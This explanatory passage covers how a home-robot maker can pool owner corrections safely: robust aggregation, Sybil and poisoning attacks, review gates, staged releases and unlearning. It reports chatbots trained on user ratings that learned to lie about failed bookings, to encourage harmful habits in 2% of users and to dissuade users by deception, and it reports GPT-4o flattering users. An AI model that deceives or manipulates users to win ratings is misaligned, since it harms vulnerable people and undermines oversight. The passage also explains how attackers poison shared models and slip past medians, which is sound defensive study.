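A server can also replace the average with a statistic that is less sensitive to extreme values. The *median* is the middle value, or the midpoint of the middle two. A *trimmed mean* drops a fixed fraction of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. For a network, the server applies either rule to each weight separately.

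Suppose a maker wants to set how close a robot should come to someone on the sofa. Users in nine homes ask for 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.2 metres. Then a user in a tenth home asks for 10 metres, perhaps as a joke. The table compares the mean, the median, a trimmed mean that drops the lowest and highest values, and a mean that counts anything above 1.5 metres as 1.5.

| Rule | Nine homes | Tenth asks for 10 m | Tenth asks for 2 m |
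|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.07 m | 1.96 m | 1.16 m |
| Median | 1.1 m | 1.1 m | 1.1 m |
| Trimmed mean | 1.07 m | 1.09 m | 1.09 m |
| Mean with clipping | 1.07 m | 1.11 m | 1.11 m |

The joke nearly doubles the mean, so every robot would stop almost two metres away, too far to hand anyone a cup of tea. The median doesn't change. But the tenth owner may instead be a wheelchair user who needs 2 metres to turn. The median and the other two robust rules would ignore her too, each giving exactly the same answer as it does for the joker. A rule based only on how far a request is from the others can't distinguish her request from the joke, because they differ in the reason for the request.

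The mean isn't much better for her. It sets the distance at 1.16 metres, which is still too close for her and a little further than everyone else wanted.

Robust rules also have weaknesses that one number doesn't reveal. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), a standard analysis, gives the error of training with a trimmed mean, leaving out constants and minor factors, as

α/√*n* + 1/√(*nm*)

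Here *m* is the number of homes, *n* is the number of examples from each, and α is the share of homes that are hostile, which must be under half. "Byzantine" describes participants that may send anything. Adding homes shrinks the second term but not the first, so if 5% of homes are hostile, a larger fleet is no safer from them. Only collecting more examples per home reduces the harm they can do. The median needs weaker assumptions but adds an error of 1/*n*, which is largest when each home has made only one or two corrections. The analysis also assumes that all honest homes draw their examples from the same source, which isn't true of households with different habits.

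An attacker can also exploit the number of weights by moving each one slightly, staying within the range of the honest homes, so that no single value looks extreme even though together they change the robot's behaviour. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the worst-case error of the per-weight median and trimmed mean is larger than the best achievable error by a factor of √*d*, where *d* is the number of weights. For a small set of 65,536 extra weights, that factor is 256. The median's good result with approach distances is therefore weak evidence of how well it protects a whole network, and better methods exist.

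### One attacker with many accounts

All these limits count accounts, and one person can open several. Security researchers call this a *Sybil attack*. According to the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), the attack can be as simple as registering fake participants that all send the same update or slight variations of it.

Enough fake accounts can distort even the median. Suppose the joker opens more accounts and requests 10 metres from each, while the nine honest homes' requests stay the same. With eight fake accounts, the median is 1.2 metres. With nine it is 5.6, halfway between 1.2 and 10, and with ten it is 10. The trimmed mean fails much sooner. Dropping one value from each end removes only one fake, so two fake accounts are enough to move the trimmed mean to 2.08 metres.

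The other limits fail more gradually as one person controls more accounts. A cap of five corrections per home stops one account from sending 200, but 40 accounts can still send 200 between them. Clipping weakens each update, but a hundred clipped updates that point the same way can add up to a hundred times the effect of one. The differential privacy guarantee still holds for each account, but the bound loosens to e^(*k*ε) for a person who controls *k* of them. In the example with the unlocked doors, 50 accounts raise the limit from 0.11% to about 15%.

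*Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) notes that the success of data poisoning rises in proportion to the number of participants the attacker controls, which makes attacks on large systems expensive. A home-robot maker can keep them expensive by accepting corrections only from accounts tied to a physical robot with its own cryptographic key. An attacker who wants 1,000 votes would then have to buy or break into 1,000 robots.

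Tertulino and colleagues compared such verification with other defences. They simulated ten hospitals that jointly trained a model to predict patient deaths, then added fake hospitals run by one attacker. The median and two similar rules withstood a minority of fakes. All the rules of this kind failed when half the participants were fakes trained on real patient records with the outcomes reversed. Verification kept performance at its normal level even when 60% of participants were fake, because the server rejected everything the fakes sent. However, verification didn't stop a verified hospital from sending bad updates. Verification followed by the median withstood both kinds of attack and added about 1% to the training time on a local system.

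The combination should also suit robots, but checking a household is harder than checking a licensed hospital. Owners resell robots and share passwords, and a criminal who hijacks 1,000 genuine accounts passes every identity check. The survey also mentions limiting how many new participants can join each round of training. That would slow a sudden influx of fake accounts, but it would also delay corrections from real customers when many join at once, such as after Christmas. An attacker could also get around the limit by opening accounts months in advance.

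Some defences look for accounts that behave too much alike. The one that Tertulino and colleagues tested stopped fake accounts that sent similar updates, but the attacker got past it by varying the updates. In a robot fleet, this kind of defence could also penalise honest users. Two hundred kosher families teaching the same rule about milk dishes may look much like one attacker with 200 accounts, especially if they teach it consistently.

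### Ditto: a personal model tied to a shared one

Li, Hu and colleagues argue that this conflict comes from making one model serve everyone. They write that robust methods "may filter out rare but informative updates". The opposite approach, which gives extra weight to the devices a model serves worst, leaves the model vulnerable to attack. When a fifth of the devices in their handwriting test supplied random labels, one such method scored 63.6%, compared with 77.3% for plain averaging. SOP's sampler has some of the same weakness because it can favour recordings that the policy fits badly.

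Their method, Ditto, trains two models on each device. The device updates a copy of the shared model *w* as in ordinary federated learning, and the server can use the median or clipping when it combines the changes. The device also trains a personal model *v*, which it never sends to anyone, to minimise

*F*(*v*) + (λ/2)‖*v* − *w*‖²

The first term measures how badly *v* fits that home's own data. The second grows as *v* moves away from the shared model, and λ sets how fast it grows. If λ is zero, the home learns only from its own data, and if λ is very large, it gets the shared model.

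With a single number such as approach distance, and *F*(*v*) equal to half the squared distance from the home's average request *x*, the best personal value is

*v* = (*x* + λ*w*) / (1 + λ)

The researchers derived the ideal λ for a case like this. Without attackers, it is σ²/(*n*τ²), where σ measures how much one home's requests vary from day to day, τ measures how much homes really differ, and *n* is the number of requests each home has made. A home with many consistent requests therefore gets a low λ, and so a loose spring. In their formula, more attackers or more extreme ones also lower the ideal λ, because they make the shared model less reliable.

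Suppose σ is 0.2 metres, τ is 0.1 metres, and the shared value is the median of 1.1 metres:

| Requests from the home | λ | Owner who asks for 1 m | Wheelchair user who asks for 2 m | Joker who asks for 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.08 m | 1.28 m | 2.88 m |
| 4 | 1 | 1.05 m | 1.55 m | 5.55 m |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.02 m | 1.85 m | 8.52 m |

So Ditto eases the conflict. The wheelchair user gets close to what she needs, the joker spoils only his own robot, and the other homes keep a shared value that neither of them has moved. But she has to ask about 20 times first. The formula is set for homes that differ by about 10 centimetres, so most of her first request is discounted as noise. A maker could fix this by letting an explicit instruction override the learned value at once, as a written household rule does.

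In the handwriting test, Ditto did well except under the most damaging attack:

| Attack | Shared model | Local models only | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 62.8% | 83.4% |
| 80% of devices supply random labels | 57.4% | 60.7% | 67.2% |
| 20% send greatly enlarged updates | 31.4% | 62.0% | 61.3% |

When enlarged updates had ruined the shared model, a device did slightly better training alone than staying tied to that model. In these tests, each device chose λ by checking it against examples it had set aside, and the researchers assumed the device could tell whether an attack was strong. Devices with very few examples used a fixed value. Most home robots would have very few examples for most subjects. If an owner has corrected the approach distance only twice, for instance, the robot has too few examples to set any aside.

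Ditto also does not make the shared model fit minorities any better. The next wheelchair user who buys a robot will still get one that starts at 1.1 metres, unless the maker keeps a separate shared value for wheelchair users that owners can choose during setup.

A personal model also offers little protection against a backdoor. Li, Hu and colleagues left such attacks to future work, but their formula suggests that the backdoor would carry over from the shared model. A home's own recordings almost never contain the attacker's cue, so the formula's first term does nothing to change how the personal model responds to it. The second term keeps pulling the personal model towards the shared one, including its backdoor.

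## Reviewing a correction before the fleet adopts it

Caps, clipping and medians limit how far one home can push a shared policy, but a maker can apply them without anyone reading the corrections. A *review gate* is a check that a proposed shared change must pass before other robots receive it. SOP's published loop has no such gate, and no home-robot maker appears to have published how it reviews what owners teach their robots. A careful maker could use seven gates, starting with those that need the fewest resources so that few changes reach those that need the most.

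| Gate | What it stops | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Complete record | Corrections that nobody could judge | A bad idea with a full record |
| 2. Agreement from independent homes | Pranks and most oddities | Mistakes that most owners share |
| 3. Stated scope | Rules sent to homes they don't suit | A scope that robots can't recognise |
| 4. Conflict with safety rules | Requests that remove a known protection | Dangers that appear only when the robot moves |
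| 5. Replay on saved episodes | Forgotten lessons and rules that apply too widely | Failures that no recording contains |
| 6. Silent comparison on live robots | Surprises in real homes | The results of actions the robot never carries out |
| 7. Human judgement | Changes that pass every test but seem wrong | Anything a tired or pressured reviewer lets through |

The record comes first because every later check depends on it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared three language models that judge text, with prices that differed at least tenfold, and found that the choice of judge mattered less than the material the judge received. When a judge hadn't seen the source that an answer had to follow, revising answers on its advice made a system worse at answering questions. A maker would probably gain more from recording why an owner objected than from paying for a better judge.

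At the second gate, the maker checks whether the number of homes meets the threshold for sharing. At the third gate, whoever proposes the change must write down which homes, people, places and situations it covers.

Some instructions conflict with safety rules as worded, so a filter can reject them before the robot moves. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) gives the example of telling a robot to pour bleach onto an electronic device. Other instructions are harmless as worded, but the robot may carry them out dangerously. In a video the researchers generated of a robot responding to "Quick, grab the red block!", the gripper touched a person's hand. They found the same kinds of unsafe behaviour when they recreated their scenes with real props.

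### What saved recordings leave out

Replay works well for checking a written rule. The software runs the rule over old recordings and gives a reviewer a list of every time the robot would have acted differently. New network weights are harder to check this way, because the usual test measures how closely the new policy's movements match those in recordings kept out of training.

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared policies' error on saved recordings with their results in 930 attempts by a low-cost arm to put a ball in a basket. After training on 200 demonstrations, the policies SmolVLA and π0.5 had almost the same error, but on the real arm SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of attempts and π0.5 in 73%. Nearly all of the difference came from attempts in which SmolVLA never moved the arm. This failure could not show up in the recordings because a human demonstrator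 always starts moving. Another policy had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts, though the comparison was uneven because its error covered a shorter stretch of movement than the others'.

The measure isn't worthless. Among the attempts in which SmolVLA did start, a lower error went with a higher success rate.

A policy can also start well and fail later. Jia (2026), in *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse*, removed four of the twelve layers of a robot policy and retrained it. The smaller version matched the original almost exactly on 600 saved recordings. When it controlled a simulated arm, it completed none of 72 attempts at moving an object into a basket, compared with 40 for the original. In 24 attempts examined more closely, it grasped the object 11 times but never got it to the basket. This single case involved compressing a policy, not correcting it, but 24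 attempts were enough to reveal a fault that did not show up on the 600 recordings.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that a policy's error against saved actions may predict its success poorly when several actions are valid. For example, if users' preferences differ, so that the knife goes in the left drawer in half the recordings and in the right drawer in the other half, a policy that always picks the correct drawer for its own home can score badly on the recordings that use the other drawer.

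So new weights need trials in which the policy controls a robot, and these are slow. At a 2026 robot-learning competition described in *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026), each team had only a few chances a day to test on real hardware. A learned simulator, which generates video of what would happen, might replace some of these trials. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), the success rates that one such simulator predicted for six policies had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones. However, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations. Ranking six different policies is also easier than detecting the small change that a week of corrections makes to one.

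A silent comparison, like the one Tesla ran in its customers' cars, shows how often the new policy would have acted differently from the old one in real homes. But the old policy still controls the robot, so the comparison can't show what would happen after the new policy made a mistake, such as failing to start moving or dropping an object halfway. A maker therefore needs closed-loop trials, where the new policy controls the robot in a test kitchen or simulation, before using it in anyone's home.

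### The pan, the milk dishes and the back door

The correction about the cast-iron pan has a complete record, because the robot asked a question and the owner explained about rust. It states a physical fact, so it needs little agreement from other homes. Its scope is every home with a cast-iron pan, and it conflicts with no safety rule. Replay might reveal a problem, though. If the robots recognise iron as poorly as in the earlier example, half of the pans on the reviewer's list will be aluminium or steel. The rule would still be right, but the robots wouldn't be ready to apply it, so the maker could improve their recognition first or have them ask when they are unsure.

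The rule about milk dishes fails the agreement gate if the maker counts all 10,000 homes and passes if it counts only families that keep kosher. The rule should therefore apply only in homes where the family says yes when the robot asks. The maker should test it in volunteers' kitchens, because 98% of the fleet's recordings come from kitchens where the rule doesn't apply, so replaying them would be nearly useless. The rule also needs a reviewer who knows how kosher kitchens work and would notice that it doesn't cover sponges.

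The scope gate should stop the request to leave the back door unlocked, because the carer's visits concern one family. If someone still proposes it for the whole fleet, the safety gate should reject it for removing a protection. If nobody had written a safety rule about locks, the change could look harmless in both replay and silent comparison because burglaries are rare, and a person reading the change would be the only remaining check.

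### Eighty-three reviewers

Reviewing every correction would take a large staff. If each of the 10,000 homes makes two corrections a day and each correction takes two minutes to review, the work comes to about 667 hours a day, enough for 83 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. Owners also correct their robots at weekends, so a maker whose staff work five days a week would need about 117 reviewers.

Many corrections don't need a reviewer. If an owner wants her towels folded in thirds, the correction can stay in her home as long as the robot checks it against the safety limits. Many others repeat one another. If software sorts a day's corrections into 400 groups of about 50, reviewing each group for ten minutes takes 67 hours, a day's work for about eight people.

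Giving every group the same ten minutes would still be a poor use of reviewers' time. Suppose that 20 groups concern safety, 80 concern social norms and 300 concern low-risk skills and tastes. Two reviewers could each spend an hour on every safety group (40 hours), one reviewer could spend 15 minutes on every social norm group (20 hours), and one could spend ten minutes on a tenth of the rest (5 hours). The total is 65 hours, slightly less than ten minutes per group would take, and the changes that could hurt somebody get 12 times as much attention. But nobody reads 270 of the low-risk groups, so the maker has to rely on the automatic gates for those.

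Grouping similar corrections can hide the one that most needs review. "Leave the back door unlocked at night" could end up among 49 requests to leave the door open while someone carries in the shopping. A reviewer who sees only a typical example would approve the group. The software should also show the corrections that differ most from the rest, and if any correction is dangerous, the whole group should go to the safety queue.

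### Can a language model do the first sorting?

Researchers have measured how well a language model separates general feedback from personal feedback, though the feedback was given to chatbots rather than robots. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash whether each piece of feedback would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. If someone requests a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the feedback is personal. A human annotator checked 165 of the model's judgments and found 86.1% right and 7.3% wrong. The annotator didn't know enough to assess the other 6.7%.

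At that rate, a model sorting 20,000 corrections a day would misfile at least 1,460 of them. This single error rate combines two kinds of mistake that do different harm. Filing the rule about the pan as personal means that other owners have to teach it again, while filing the back-door request as universal brings it a step closer to being adopted in every home.

Filters also miss bad material. In *DKL* (2026), a language model rated question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded every pair that scored below 10. Even this strict cut-off removed only about 71% of the pairs that people had identified as badly formed.

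A maker can allow for such errors if it measures them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's rates of true and false alarms into its estimates instead of treating each verdict as correct. In the simplest version of that idea, if the model flags a share *p* of all corrections, the true share of dangerous ones is

(*p* − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

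Suppose tests on labelled examples show that the model flags 90% of dangerous corrections and 5% of harmless ones, and that it flags 6% of a day's 20,000 corrections. The share that is dangerous is then about (0.06 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 1.2%, which is roughly 235 corrections. The model has caught about 212 of them and missed about 24. The maker doesn't know which ones the model missed, but it can have people search for them in a sample of the unflagged corrections.

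Language models seem less reliable later, when they have to judge whether a change is an improvement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise chatbot answers with and without the user's feedback. They then took the cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, without showing it the feedback, which answer was better. In real conversations, it chose the fixed answer in 34% of cases for one revising model and 54% for another. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro had also decided which answers were fixed, after seeing the feedback, and on real conversations those verdicts agreed only weakly with a person's. The results are firmer for errors the researchers planted, where the judge chose correctly in 54.6% and 80.9% of cases. The judge tended to favour a more polished style. A judge comparing two videos of a robot clearing the kitchen might likewise prefer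 the quicker, tidier one, in which the robot puts the iron pan in the dishwasher, unless the maker also shows it the owner's objection.

These results support using a language model to sort the queue and people to approve the corrections that leave it. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) describes a way to make the sorting cheaper. A cheap model judges each case first and passes it to a stronger model if its confidence is below a cut-off. The cut-off is set to guarantee a chosen rate of agreement with human annotators. For a robot fleet, the last step should be a person. The guarantee covers only agreement with annotators, so it wouldn't help with a mistake they share.

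### How a flattering update passed its checks

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update had passed several checks of this kind, but the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores a model is trained to increase. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

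Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Their article and the company's account describe what each check showed:

| Check | Result | Why it didn't stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on prepared prompts | Generally good | None of the tests required for release measured flattery |
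| Safety tests | Among the best of the candidate versions | They mostly covered direct harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily | Flattery raises both measures |
| Expert testers | Some said it felt slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the trial |

The user trial was a weak check on the model because OpenAI had trained it partly on user ratings, and ratings were also among the results the company examined in such trials. If training had taught the model to win approval in the wrong way, that behavior would tend to improve its results in the trial too. Adding more users wouldn't have helped. The update would also have passed a gate that required only agreement from independent homes, because many people independently like being praised.

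OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged flattery and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about flattery. In both accounts, people noticed something that the measurements had missed, and the company released the update anyway. OpenAI said this was "the wrong call" and promised to let such doubts block a release even when the numbers look good.

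A robot maker can copy that rule by letting its reviewers stop a change without first proving it harmful. It should also test each version against both a fixed standard and the previous version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version OpenAI returned to was itself too flattering, and a test that looked only for changes from March could have missed that.

### Two users in a hundred

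User ratings can also teach a model to treat a few people badly while behaving well with everyone else. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024, published at ICLR 2025). The main chatbot was Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training, and in most settings another copy of it played the users. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down.

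In one setting, the chatbot's booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim the booking had gone through. In another, users described a harmful habit, such as gambling, and some gave good ratings if the chatbot encouraged the habit.

When only 2% of users in that second setting rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from notes about their character, telling them to go ahead while giving sensible advice to the rest. It could use almost any clue to tell users apart. In a variation with equal numbers of both kinds of user, their descriptions differed only in favourite colour, and the model learned to encourage the people who liked red.

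The model trained with 2% vulnerable users did no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. In a fleet of 10,000 homes, 2% is 200 households. A reviewer who checks 50 homes at random has a 36% chance of picking none of them, and the harm would barely change the fleet's average ratings. The maker has to look separately at the homes where a mistake would do the most harm, such as those of people who live alone and rarely contradict the robot.

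Williams and colleagues also tested a veto on user ratings. They had GPT-4o-mini, rather than people, check each conversation and remove it from the training data if the model classified it as harmful, however highly the user had rated it. They tried four versions, including one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples, and none was clearly the best.

The veto often reduced the harm but didn't reliably remove it. In the conversations about harmful habits, it filtered out most of the blatant cases, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the veto stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The vetoing model often allowed this, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't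 see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive. Similarly, if a robot's maker vetoed false claims that it had cleaned the oven, the robot might learn to persuade its owner that the oven was clean enough.

Adding ordinary safety examples made the model look safer than it was. Its scores on the standard tests improved, but it still encouraged harmful habits almost as much, even when these examples made up to 75% of the training data.

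The researchers designed artificial settings with exploitable ratings, so the study doesn't show how often this would happen with real customers. Larger models, with up to 27 billion weights, also learned harmful behaviour. The main lesson for a robot maker is that it has to review the trained policy as well as each correction, because approving the corrections doesn't establish that the policy is acceptable.

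### Who should approve a shared change

The maker is the obvious candidate to review a correction. It has the recordings, the test robots and engineers who understand them, and customers will blame it if something goes wrong. It can also reject a dangerous change within hours. The strongest reason not to let it decide alone is that it profits when people like the product and keep using it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, how often people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure inside OpenAI. A robot company might similarly favour changes that reduce complaints or spending on remote operators, and 200 families with an unusual need would have little effect on either figure.

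Outside reviewers would have less to gain from a release. A panel could include carers, wheelchair users and people who run kosher kitchens, who would notice problems that a team of engineers might miss. But outsiders see only what the maker shows them, often depend on it for payment, and would need access to records from strangers' homes. A panel could study the 20 safety groups in a day's corrections, but would be too slow to study all 400.

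A vote of users would let the people who live with the result decide, including those who never complain. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reported that OpenAI was considering something similar and exploring ways to bring broader, democratic feedback into ChatGPT's default behaviour. A vote makes sense when all the robots need the same harmless convention, such as which sound to make before entering a room. It is a bad way to decide about dishes, because 9,800 households can outvote 200 on a matter that barely affects the majority. Voters can also be wrong about facts, as most owners would be about rinsing chicken, and an attacker can vote from many accounts.

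The last option is to let each household accept or refuse each correction. The best argument for this is in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which acknowledges that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference". A kosher family can accept the rules about milk dishes, and nobody else has to think about them. However, people who receive 60 proposals a year will soon approve them without reading them, and guests and children get no say. Ten optional changes also give the maker 1,024 possible combinations to support. A household can accept or refuse a written rule by itself, but it can't accept new weights for scrubbing pans without also accepting whatever else the same training run changed.

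Choosing who decides according to what is at stake avoids the worst of these problems. The maker can approve facts and motor skills, such as the rule about the pan, once they pass the tests. Households can choose their own norms and tastes. For changes that affect safety, the maker should need the agreement of outside reviewers, who could block a release but not order one. User votes can inform the defaults without deciding them.

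The maker would still classify each change, so it could avoid outside review by labelling a risky change as a matter of taste. The outside reviewers should therefore be able to draw their own random sample from the changes that the maker has labelled low-risk.

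## Releasing an update in stages and withdrawing it

A change that passes every review gate can still fail in a kitchen unlike any the maker has tested. In a *staged release*, the maker first sends the change to a small part of the fleet, then sends it to more robots only if the results are acceptable. SOP's almost immediate updates suited a laboratory, but a maker with robots in 10,000 homes might try an update in 300 homes for two weeks, then in 3,000 for another two, and then in the rest.

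### Choosing the homes and the stop rules

Employees and volunteers are the easiest to recruit, but their homes don't represent the fleet well. The trial should also include homes with toddlers, wheelchair users, visiting carers, cramped kitchens and robots that have many local adaptations. A random sample of 300 homes would contain only about six that keep kosher, so the maker should invite more of those families.

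The trial also needs a comparison group. The maker could recruit 600 homes, pair similar ones, and randomly pick one home in each pair to receive the update. The other home keeps the old version for the same two weeks. Without this group, if robots broke more plates in late December, the maker couldn't tell whether the update was the cause or the robots were washing more dishes over Christmas.

Even with 300 homes in each group, the trial will reveal only large differences. Suppose robots break something in 12 of the comparison homes (4%) and 18 of the updated ones (6%). If the update had no effect, a gap at least that large would still appear in about a quarter of trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 4% to 6%, the maker would need about 1,860 homes in each group.

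The maker should write its stop rules before the trial begins, because a team that has worked on an update for months can usually find reasons to discount a bad result. OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update even though some testers thought it felt off. The maker could stop a release immediately after one injury, or after a robot leaves one door unlocked without permission. For more common problems, it could stop if people in updated homes make clearly more corrections than people in the comparison group. It should apply that rule separately to groups such as kosher households, because their complaints would barely change the overall average.

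The rules should also set how often the maker checks the results. A maker that tests for a difference once, at the usual 5% significance level, will wrongly find one for 5% of harmless updates. If it checks ten times during the trial at the same level, it will do so for about 19%.

Makers of medical devices have similar rules. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends setting acceptance criteria in advance. If an update fails them and the maker can't fix the problem, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the update. The guidance also recommends comparing each new version with both the previous version and the original. If a maker compared only neighbouring versions and accepted a one-point drop in success each time, ten updates could lower success by ten points.

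A robot should load new software only between tasks, so that its policy doesn't change while it is carrying a pan of hot oil. SOP's robots switched between attempts, but one household chore can take many attempts. A robot that switches halfway through clearing the kitchen might put the remaining dishes in a different place. It is safer to wait until the robot is on its charger and has no unfinished chores. The FDA gives a similar example of a device that updates automatically while idle, and asks how the maker will verify safety features such as alarms afterwards. A home robot could test its emergency stop before starting the next chore.

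### What 300 trouble-free homes can show

Suppose the trial ends and the update has hurt nobody in the 300 homes. Let *p* be the chance that it causes an incident in any one home during a period as long as the trial. If the homes are independent, the chance of seeing no incidents is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 3/300 = 1%

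The trial therefore can't exclude incidents in about 100 of the fleet's 10,000 homes. The same calculation gives the limits for other trials:

| Homes without an incident | 95% upper limit per home | Homes affected in a fleet of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

To rule out a harm that affects one home in 10,000, a trial would need about 30,000 homes without trouble, three times as many as the fleet has. Running the trial for longer helps less than it seems to, because a robot that copes with a particular lock on Monday will probably cope with it on Tuesday. If the chance of harm is instead 1 in 10,000 per home per night, a fleet of 10,000 would have about one case every night.

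The limit is also valid only if the maker hears about every incident. If owners report only one in three, the upper limit for 300 homes rises to 3%, or 300 homes across the fleet. The overall limit is a poor guide to the risk in small groups. With no incidents in six kosher homes, the upper limit for such homes is 39%, and it falls to about 5% with none in 60.

Staged release is better at limiting damage than at proving that an update is safe. If an update harms one home in 50, a trial in 300 homes will almost certainly reveal it, and will harm about six homes instead of the 200 that a full release would harm. If it harms one in 1,000, the trial has only a 26% chance of producing even one incident.

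### Creating rare dangers on purpose

Makers can test rare dangers much faster by creating them deliberately. Suppose a toddler reaches into a drawer as the robot closes it in one chore out of 1,000, and the robot fails to stop one time in ten. It would then trap a hand in one chore out of 10,000. To rule out that rate with 95% confidence by watching ordinary chores, the maker would need to see about 30,000 chores without an accident. In a test kitchen, engineers can put a dummy hand in the drawer every time, and 30 trials without a failure are enough to show with the same confidence that the robot fails less than one time in ten.

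To rule out a rate of one trapped hand per million chores, the maker needs about 3,000 trials with the dummy. It would probably have to run them on an automated rig, or in a simulator whose predictions it has checked on real robots. The method also works only for dangers that somebody has thought of and whose frequency the maker can estimate. For other dangers, the robot needs limits on its force, speed and access to locks that apply regardless of what the policy has learned.

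Some harms, such as burglaries, are too rare or too delayed to show up in a two-week trial, so the maker should count what leads to them, such as unlocked doors.

The maker therefore has to test for injuries, fires and unlocked doors before any customer receives the update. It must also test for damage that owners can't undo, such as mixing a kosher family's meat and milk dishes. It can then use the trial in homes to find problems that are common and reversible, such as plates in the wrong cupboard.

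### Withdrawing a rule or a set of weights

A rule stored as an explicit entry is the easiest change to withdraw. The maker deletes the rule from the server, as Alexa's guardrail did with bad rewrites, and each robot drops it when it next connects. A robot that is offline will keep following the rule, so risky rules should expire unless the server renews them. Deleting a rule doesn't repair damage that robots have already done by following it, such as stripping the oil from an iron pan.

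To withdraw a lesson from a network, the maker can restore earlier weights. This is fast if each robot keeps the previous version in storage, because the maker only has to send an instruction to switch. But the old weights lack every good lesson learned since. Suppose version 8.4 taught robots to scrub iron pans gently but also to leave back doors unlocked, and the maker notices only after releasing 8.5 and 8.6. Returning to 8.3 stops the robots from leaving doors unlocked, but they also lose the lesson about iron pans and everything the two later versions taught.

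The maker can try to recover those lessons by retraining 8.3 on the newer recordings, leaving out the bad ones. The result is a new policy, so it has to go through the tests again. Some of the newer corrections may be misleading, because owners were correcting faults that 8.3 never had. If 8.6 pressed too hard on pans and owners taught it to press more lightly, the same corrections could make a policy based on 8.3 press too lightly to clean them. The maker can find such cases only if each record includes the software version.

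Withdrawing a smaller update removes fewer good lessons. But each update needs its own trial, and a maker that spends four weeks on every trial can finish only 13 a year if it runs them one after another.

Restoring old weights can also break local adaptations that a household made on the withdrawn version. Written rules should survive, as they do in an ordinary update, but extra local weights trained to adjust version 8.6 may have unpredictable effects on version 8.3. The robot should therefore save its local weights before each update. If the maker withdraws the update, the robot can restore the old version along with the local weights saved for it, then replay the corrections its owner has made since the update and ask about any that no longer work.

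### Removing one home's data from a network

Sometimes the maker needs to remove only what the network learned from one home, because the owner asks or turns out to be an attacker. The only reliable method is to retrain the network without that home's recordings, starting from a version that was never trained on them. This is expensive and requires a record of which home each recording came from. A maker could reduce the cost by collecting requests and retraining once a month.

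In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that takes less computation. They divide the data into groups, train a separate model on each group, and combine the models' predictions. If 10,000 homes are split into 100 equal groups, removing one home's data means retraining one model on 1% of the data. The drawback is that each model learns from only 1% of the data. Combining predictions is also harder for robots than for image classifiers, because the average of two safe movements may not be safe.

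*Approximate unlearning* changes the finished network so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. A simple version adjusts the weights to minimise

*L*(kept recordings) − β*L*(removed recordings)

Here *L* is the training loss, and β sets how strongly the policy forgets the removed recordings. Because of the minus sign, training moves the policy away from what they show. If they show an owner scrubbing a pan well, forgetting them this way could make every robot worse at scrubbing.

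It is also hard to verify that the network has forgotten. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues found that several approximate unlearning methods failed to remove the effects of poisoned data from image classifiers and language models, even with a fairly large computing budget. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that compressing a language model can restore knowledge it seemed to have forgotten. After unlearning with methods designed to protect its other abilities, the model retained 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average, but 83% once its weights were rounded to four bits. Makers often compress networks to fit them on a robot's computer. Neither study tested robot policies, but after a suspected attack a maker would be safer restoring weights from before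 the hostile data arrived, or retraining without that data.
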